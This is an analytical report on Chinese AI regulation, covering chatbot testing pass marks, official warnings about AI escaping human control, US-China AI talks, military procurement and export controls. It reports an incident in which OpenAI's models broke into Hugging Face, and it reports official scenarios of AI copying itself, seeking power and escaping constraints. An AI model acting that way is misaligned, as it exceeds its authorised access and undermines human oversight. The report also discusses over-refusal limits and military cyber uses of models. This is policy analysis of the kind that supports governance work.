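China added AI to its state-security doctrine gradually. In 2017 the State Council, the country's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition. In May 2023 Xi's commission asked for better security governance of online data and AI, and in July 2024 the party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision.

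On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's two dozen most senior leaders, held a study session on AI. Xi said the technology brought unprecedented opportunities and risks. He wanted laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to keep it safe and controllable. He also called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, treating both unsafe AI and dependence on foreign technology as matters for the state to control.

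Regulators issued the national standard for testing chatbots on the same day. A draft had been public since May 2024, so the standard cannot have resulted from the session. The draft built on a technical document from February 2024, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

### The filing duty

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023. The Measures govern the services directly, while the testing documents support them, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

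Providers must uphold "socialist core values" and keep their models from producing banned content, such as calls to overthrow the state. A provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which describes almost any chatbot open to the public. Officials can warn a company that breaks the rules, order it to fix the problem or suspend the service.

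China's model release rules extended older internet controls, which had already given officials most of the tools they needed to regulate chatbots. Online services that could influence public opinion had needed security assessments since 2018, and companies had been filing their recommendation algorithms since 2022.

The regulator also softened its proposal. Its April 2023 draft would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, whereas the final text calls for them to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The final text also exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Under Xi's doctrine, officials are supposed to balance development with security, and in these changes they gave more weight to development.

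### How a chatbot passes the test

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) contains most of the detail of China's model release rules. The standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, was issued in April 2025 and took effect on 1 November that year. It lists 31 risks and describes how to check a model for them. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it.

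The checks begin with the training data. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of a sample from it is "illegal and unhealthy". After filtering, people examine at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, at least 98% of which must pass.

The finished model faces three sets of questions:

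| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the 31 risks |
| The model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. It draws 1,000 questions from the first question bank, and its reviewers find 934 of the chatbot's answers acceptable. A second check, using keywords and text-classification software, accepts 921, so the model passes both checks.

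The company then tests refusals. The chatbot refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%), which is enough, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%), so it fails. Its engineers retrain it to be less cautious. The new version wrongly refuses only 9 questions (3%), but it refuses only 279 of those it should (93%), so it fails again. A third version refuses 287 of the questions it should refuse (95.7%) and 13 of those it should answer (4.3%), so it passes.

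The limit on wrong refusals prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot silent on politics. The questions that a general-purpose chatbot should answer must include some about China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, so the chatbot has to discuss politics in acceptable terms.

The 90% pass mark is an average over all the risks, so a model can pass while failing every question on one of them. For example, the bank needs only 50 questions on the promotion of ethnic hatred. If a company writes 50 and has 2,000 questions in all, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. The model could fail all of these, plus 75 other questions, and still pass.

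The company must update the question banks at least once a month and reassess the model after important changes. It also needs staff to monitor the service, and it must tell users that it may suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material.

### Political control and other kinds of safety

Translators of the standard must choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*. The official English title, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), uses "security". CSET's translators mostly chose "safety", reasoning that the drafters were mainly concerned with preventing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. Much of the test is about politics, which neither word conveys.

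The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, as well as terrorism and pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

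The list therefore mixes censorship with protections that a democratic regulator might also want, but the standard sets stricter requirements for the first two groups. Each of their 17 risks needs at least 50 test questions, while each of the other risks needs at least 20. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the "core values" group and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard sets no keyword minimum for privacy or health.

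Other clauses deal with system security. Companies must check their models for hidden back doors, fix software vulnerabilities, watch for attacks and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it. These duties help prevent sabotage and misuse regardless of what a chatbot says about politics.

The 31 risks do not include loss of human control, and testers do not have to measure whether a model can break into networks or help someone make a biological weapon. If a chatbot gave instructions for a weapon, reviewers could probably fail that answer for promoting terrorism or endangering health, but they would learn little about what the model could do with tools and several hours to work. This emphasis on output fits Guo and Zhang's finding that terms about generated content and labelling are central to the Chinese texts they studied.

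After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a commentary appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, titled *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). In it, Zhong Yan (2026) argued that an AI's actions as a whole can be unsafe even if every sentence it produces is safe, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a plan its designers never imagined. Zhong blamed the accident partly on American neglect of safety. But the Chinese test has the same weakness, since it judges a model one answer at a time, and the 2023 rules would not cover an unreleased model such as the one involved in the attack.

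The filing duty is a case of enabling, as worry about political stability probably explains why China was so early to require companies to assess chatbots before launch. But the assessment also includes some real safety requirements. China might eventually have adopted the checks on privacy, discrimination and back doors without a doctrine of political security, since the European Union has imposed duties on AI developers without one. The political part of the assessment would be much harder to explain without the doctrine.

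### How loss of control entered official policy

Chinese officials have written about models escaping control since at least September 2024. That month, a safety framework produced under the internet regulator's guidance warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls this the first explicit scenario of its kind in China.

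In September 2025, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and introduced a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The framework sorts dangers into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and those that its use creates for society. Xi used similar categories in July 2026, when he told a conference in Shanghai to watch for AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks" and said it should "always remain under human control".

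In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. Developers are to become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should have the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines come closer to addressing the problem Zhong Yan described than the chatbot test does.

Most of this language predates the July attack, so the attack cannot have started the concern, but it may have led party writers to be more direct. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an essay by Qing Yuan (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that humans did not expect and could even threaten human survival.

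According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language about existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post also cautions that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst".

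In an extract that the journal published later that month as *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a fair and reasonable global AI governance system together"), Qing's remedies include safety red lines, better monitoring and reasonable room for companies to experiment. Qing did not ask anyone to slow down, and the state-run Global Times had already dismissed Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese developers do not seem to be slowing down. The LessWrong post reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the process Qing warned about.

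### What binds companies

Chinese policy on AI combines enforceable rules with plans and warnings, and official announcements do not always make the difference clear.

| Text | What it contains | Force for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures, 2023 | Content bans, security assessment, filing | Binding |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Question banks and pass marks | Recommended, but supports the filing |
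| Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | Risks, including loss of control, and suggested responses | Guidance |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | Support for AI research, risk monitoring and supervision | The law is binding, but its AI clause addresses the state |
| Guidelines on agents, 2026 | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour | Guidance, partly worded as duties |
| Planning agency's promise, November 2026 | Future laws and life-cycle safety standards | None yet |
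| *Qiushi* essay, November 2026 | Warnings and proposals | None |

The testing standard's legal force is the least clear. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so a company does not automatically break the law by ignoring it. But its introduction describes it as support for filing and testing, so a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing has a strong reason to meet the pass marks. The 90% requirement is in the main text, while the bank sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix marked "for reference", which gives officials some room to adjust them.

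CSET's translators question how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Their doubt is reasonable, because officials can check 1,000 answers far more easily than they can establish whether a developer obtained consent for all the personal information in its training data.

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, combines the doctrine with AI policy. It requires cybersecurity work to follow party leadership and the holistic view of national security. Under its new clause on AI, the state should support research, algorithms and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Regulators could use the clause to justify future rules, but it does not itself require developers to test for loss of control.

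Those rules may be coming. The news site ifeng reported that on 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover models during training and internal use, which the filing duty does not. For now, China's binding release rules regulate a chatbot's political content much more strictly than its ability to escape.

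### From the 2024 nuclear statement to the 2026 incident channel

Chinese and American officials have also used the language of human control with each other. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government recorded this in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and agreed on no way to check compliance. The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so it does not limit the use of AI in early-warning systems that could give a leader a false warning of incoming missiles.

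Formal talks resumed slowly under President Trump. He and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first AI dialogue since Trump's return.

At the September summit in Washington, China and the United States set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments put these commitments in writing, and the wording of the American fact sheet, in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), closely matches that in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Neither account defines an incident, names the officials who would use the channel, or sets a date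 for opening it.

The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept writing "artificial intelligence". In the official Chinese account of the leaders' next meeting, Trump speaks of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence. The difference does little harm in speeches, but officials will need a common definition to decide whether an event should be reported through the incident channel.

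### The different accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The Chinese account, by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), has one sentence from Xi on AI. He said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Yang and Wang do not say that Trump agreed, and they do not mention guardrails or military AI.

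American officials described a broader understanding the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed "to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that they had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Later in the interview, he said only that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

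A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would prevent a drone from choosing a target by itself, but a rule covering only major operations would let a general approve an attack and leave thousands of smaller choices to machines. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

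| Commitment | American record | Chinese record |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear decisions, 2024 | Written | Written |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Written | Written |
| "Joint guardrails", November 2026 | Spoken by Trump | Not mentioned |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Spoken by Bessent | Not mentioned |
| AI under human control in general, November 2026 | No written commitment found | Written, as Xi's view |

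It is also unclear whether the September dialogue met by its November deadline, or whether the two governments counted the leaders' meeting.

### Whether security language helps the talks

The hopeful view is that two rivals can cooperate against a shared danger. If officials in Beijing and Washington each see a runaway model as a threat to the state, they have a reason to warn each other even without trust or shared values. Qing Yuan makes a version of this argument, writing that such risks cross borders too quickly for any one country to manage. Fudan University (2026) is similarly optimistic about the May summit, saying that it helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The best evidence for this view is the 2024 nuclear statement, which the two governments agreed on while Washington was tightening its chip controls.

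The September summit produced no breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought its working groups could keep disputes from growing. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

But the same language can give each side reasons to withhold information. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test in Hangzhou and breaks into a hospital's computers in Ohio. To help the hospital quickly, Chinese officials would have to say which weakness the agent used and perhaps what else it can do. Chen Yixin, China's state security minister, wrote in September that American models could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Officials who believe that may hesitate to describe a working attack to Washington. American officials would face the same choice after an accident at OpenAI, and their government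 will not publish its framework for testing models.

Each government also doubts the other's motives. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted the September talks because it feared losing the AI race, and they predicted further controls on China. The Commerce Department announced new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent then gave an interview in which he praised the agreement on military AI and called for American companies to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

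Qing Yuan's essay contains the same tension. It warns of a threat to all humanity, then accuses "individual countries" of treating AI too broadly as a security issue, which it says has damaged trust and held back cooperation on military AI. China is open to a similar charge, since its doctrine treats nearly every part of public life as a security matter. Qing proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. That could build some trust, but it would postpone talks on the dangers the essay calls most alarming.

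Trump and Xi also disagree about whether to have international rules at all. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Security language seems to help the two governments agree on a general danger and a telephone line, but it has not yet led them to accept limits on their own systems that the other could check. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a review of the May summit by specialists for Stanford's DigiChina project, refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels, and that description still fits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

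## Chinese military procurement and controls on technology

The best public evidence of how China's armed forces want to use AI comes from their tenders. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes thousands of them, partly to attract companies that have never worked for it. The Chinese government discloses less about its efforts to keep Chinese AI technology and specialists in the country and to get companies to use Chinese chips.

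### Intelligentised warfare, military-civil fusion and self-reliance

The PLA calls fighting with AI and other new technologies "intelligentised" warfare. In official doctrine, it is the third stage of modernisation, after machinery and then networks and data. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council called for the technology to become "a strong support to command and decision-making" (translation used in Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, *China's Military AI Wish List*, 2026).

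Military-civil fusion is the strategy of joining the civilian and defence economies so that the army can draw on commercial technology. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the strategy to President Hu Jintao in 2007 and an earlier form of it to Deng Xiaoping in 1978. Xi Jinping made it a central part of his defence policy. Officials now use the phrase less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

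Self-reliance means replacing foreign technology, above all American chips. Many PLA tenders turn this aim into a purchasing condition by requiring domestic products.

### Who supplies the army

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find the notices and extract the details, and checked a subset by hand. They defined AI-related broadly, including vision models, drones, logistics systems and virtual reality. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

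Of the top 15 suppliers, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions linked to the defence sector. One of them, the state-owned defence company China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts. But 243 of the 338 suppliers reported no state ownership. These "nontraditional vendors" won 764 contracts, more than either of the other two groups. Their contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned companies.

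The category relies on companies' own disclosures. Its most successful member, iFlytek Digital, belonged to iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were among the new owners. iFlytek had helped build police surveillance systems in Xinjiang and Tibet. Some of these vendors may therefore be closer to the state than their classification implies.

The sample also leaves out classified purchases and has a gap in early 2023. The 2,090 notices that give a price add up to $535.5 million, less than the combined $800 million ceiling of the four agreements that the Pentagon signed with AI companies in July 2025. This total is a poor guide to China's spending on military AI because the most sensitive contracts are the least likely to appear. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although the study reports 16%.

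McFaul and colleagues do not claim that military-civil fusion brought in the new suppliers. Companies have their own reasons to bid, including subsidies and the chance of more profitable contracts that the army never advertises. But the study supports the 2022 US chip rule's argument that military-civil fusion makes military buyers hard to identify. Most of the private vendors and research institutions are not under US sanctions, so an exporter could not identify them by checking a sanctions list.

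### DeepSeek, Qwen and American chips

Commercial language models now appear in many of the tenders. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of PLA procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, all from a six-month period. Private companies won most of the contracts.

McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes several of these requests. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a network on which soldiers practise hacking) that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". That August another unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. A third request was for software to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

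The PLA has also shown interest in other developers. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises records published by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In October 2024 the PLA asked for Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, and in January 2026 it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. The committees also reported, with "moderate confidence", that visits by people associated with a military cyber intelligence unit pointed to a channel between the unit and Zhipu. They did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek.

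A model with published weights suits an army because the army can run it on its own computers without the developer's help or knowledge. A tender for a DeepSeek system is therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek itself works for the military. For the same reason, a Chinese developer would find it hard to impose a usage limit like Anthropic's on the PLA, even if it wanted to.

The Chinese army still seeks American hardware despite the policy of self-reliance. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100s, which US rules then barred from China, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. This contradicts Jensen Huang's claim, as head of Nvidia, that the Chinese military "simply can't rely" on American chips. The requests do not prove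 that the army received the hardware. Reuters found similar evidence in tenders and patents but, according to TechCentral, which carried its investigation, could not determine whether the army had stockpiled the chips before the US restrictions.

Sunny Cheung told Reuters that he saw the Chinese army's suppliers moving towards Huawei (Taipei Times, 2025). Reuters could not confirm the trend, but its own review found military affiliates using and seeking Huawei chips.

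A Reuters investigation found that Chinese military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems. The investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), drew on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents.

### Testing and human control

Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 PLA requests for AI-related products from the same two years. The requests contain many performance targets. In one, the PLA sought cameras that can identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy. In another, it sought battlefield communications with "low response latency, and high reliability". The PLA also pays for some testing tools. McFaul and colleagues report that a state-owned drone maker won a contract to develop a way to verify how well the sensors on its Rainbow-4 drone perform.

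These requirements concern how well a product works. It is much harder to find a public tender that requires an officer to approve each target, limits what the software may do alone, or requires the supplier to report failures. Such duties may exist in classified contracts or internal regulations. Most of the requests are for small projects, often with deadlines of three to six months, and a prototype may not need the rules that would apply to a finished weapon. The requests have since disappeared from the internet and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check them for terms it missed.

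Articles in the army's newspaper promise human control. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 articles from the *People's Liberation Army Daily* for phrases that give the final decision to a human commander. He found 45 articles with such language in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Much of that growth reflects the newspaper's increased coverage of AI, since the share of its AI articles containing such language rose only from about 5% to 6%. Lim treats the articles as evidence of the military's official position, because the newspaper publishes nothing without authorisation, but he does not claim that officers believe it.

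Official enthusiasm for AI also makes that position harder to maintain. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim connects this to Xi's purges, which by January 2026 had removed five of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Officers whose judgement the leadership distrusts are unlikely to be a strong check on software the army bought to improve on it.

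Some Chinese military researchers have raised concrete safety problems. Cheung and Lau cite specialists at an army artillery academy who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others criticised tests with small samples and results that researchers could not reproduce when networks were under stress. They propose remedies such as verification and human oversight, but commanders are not obliged to follow recommendations in journal articles.

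China appears to have published no counterpart to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons or Britain's JSP 936. Without published rules to compare over time, outsiders cannot tell whether the push for intelligentised warfare has weakened or strengthened the army's safety requirements.

### The export catalogue

China's main published control on AI technology is a catalogue that the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry maintain. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes its three levels. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need a licence to export restricted ones, and can export everything else after registering the contract.

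China added AI technologies to its list of restricted exports on 28 August 2020. The new entries included "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis", which describes the recommendation algorithm behind TikTok. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would therefore have needed Beijing's permission to transfer the algorithm to an American buyer.

On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed a much larger change. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026") proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), it would also prohibit exports of the core technology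 of models trained on sensitive state data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. Designs for some advanced AI chips would need a licence.

Public comments closed on 15 November, and it is unclear when the ministries will adopt a final version. One part has applied since 16 October and requires anyone exporting a listed technology to first register the recipient, destination and intended use. This includes cases where a foreigner gains ownership or control of technology inside China.

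Suppose a company in Shenzhen has developed a model in the restricted category, and a hospital group in Jakarta wants to use it. Under the ministry's explanation, published by Xinhua, the company could let the hospitals send questions to the model over the internet without an export licence. Installing the model on the hospitals' own servers would require one. If the company instead ran the model on its own cloud servers in Indonesia, it could get an automatic licence.

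The Chinese ministry's test is whether the restricted technology itself leaves the country. This is narrower than the test the US Commerce Department applied in June 2026, when it treated a foreign customer's use of Anthropic's models as requiring a licence.

The ministry says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI "under human control", but the draft neither requires anyone to test a model nor restricts how companies use these technologies inside China. It also exempts technology already in the public domain and lets companies get an automatic licence to publish restricted technology as open source.

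The exemption could undermine the stated purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If Zhipu can publish such a model freely, requiring a licence for private sales of similar technology will not keep that technology from criminals. The report says the State Council wants a Chinese open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which is a plausible reason for the exemption. The report is a political document that compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, but the exemption is easier to understand as industrial policy than as a safety measure.

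### Chips, travel and the sale of Manus

Beijing's other controls rely on pressure and individual decisions.

| Control | Authority | What it requires | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia purchases | Internet regulator and other agencies | Companies must justify or avoid purchases, and need approval for imports | In effect, without a published rule |
| State-funded data centres | Not publicly named | New projects must use Chinese AI chips | Reported in November 2025, current force unclear |
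| Travel by AI specialists | Not publicly named | Leading specialists should avoid the United States | Reported in early 2025, current force unclear |
| Meta's purchase of Manus | Commerce Ministry, then the economic planning agency | The parties must cancel the sale | Prohibited in April 2026 |

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. McFaul and Bresnick write that by April 2026 Beijing had issued guidance to limit Chinese AI developers' use of foreign chips, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba had promised to run their models on more Chinese ones. The H200s held up in Hong Kong in November are the best evidence that the pressure continued.

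Reuters reported the data-centre rule, citing sources who said that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed. The Wall Street Journal reported the travel advice. Officials reportedly feared that specialists might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as leverage. Neither instruction is public, so a company or researcher cannot easily learn its limits or appeal against it.

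Manus, which makes AI agents, began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December. In January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with the rules on technology exports and foreign investment, and in April the National Development and Reform Commission prohibited the sale. The registration rule of October 2026 would give officials earlier notice of a similar sale, because it covers transfers of technology abroad and changes of ownership.

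None of these four measures requires a developer to make a model safer. The questions about the H20 came closest, but they concerned the security of a chip.

### Retaliation or older ambitions

Some of China's controls clearly followed American moves. Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* points out that the AI entries of August 2020 appeared three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with ByteDance. The entries could not have been a response to the first broad US chip controls, which came two years later.

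Beijing's later actions do not fit simple retaliation. In December 2023, two months after Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing shortened the catalogue from 164 items to 134, according to Covington's *China Revises Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023). The Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the United States promised to allow H20 sales again, so Beijing was then resisting American chips that Washington wanted to sell. The goal of self-reliance is older than the US controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a practical reason to share it, because it is risky to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

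The motives for the October 2026 draft are mixed. The ministry called it routine and said it was not aimed at any country. Cui Fan, a professor quoted by Global Times, linked it to foreign governments that restrict China's research while trying to extract Chinese technology. The draft also covers 12 technologies for making solar panels, an industry China already dominates. Protecting a commercial lead explains those entries better than national security does, and it may explain some of the AI entries too. Beijing made a similar choice in July 2025, when it added battery technologies to the catalogue.
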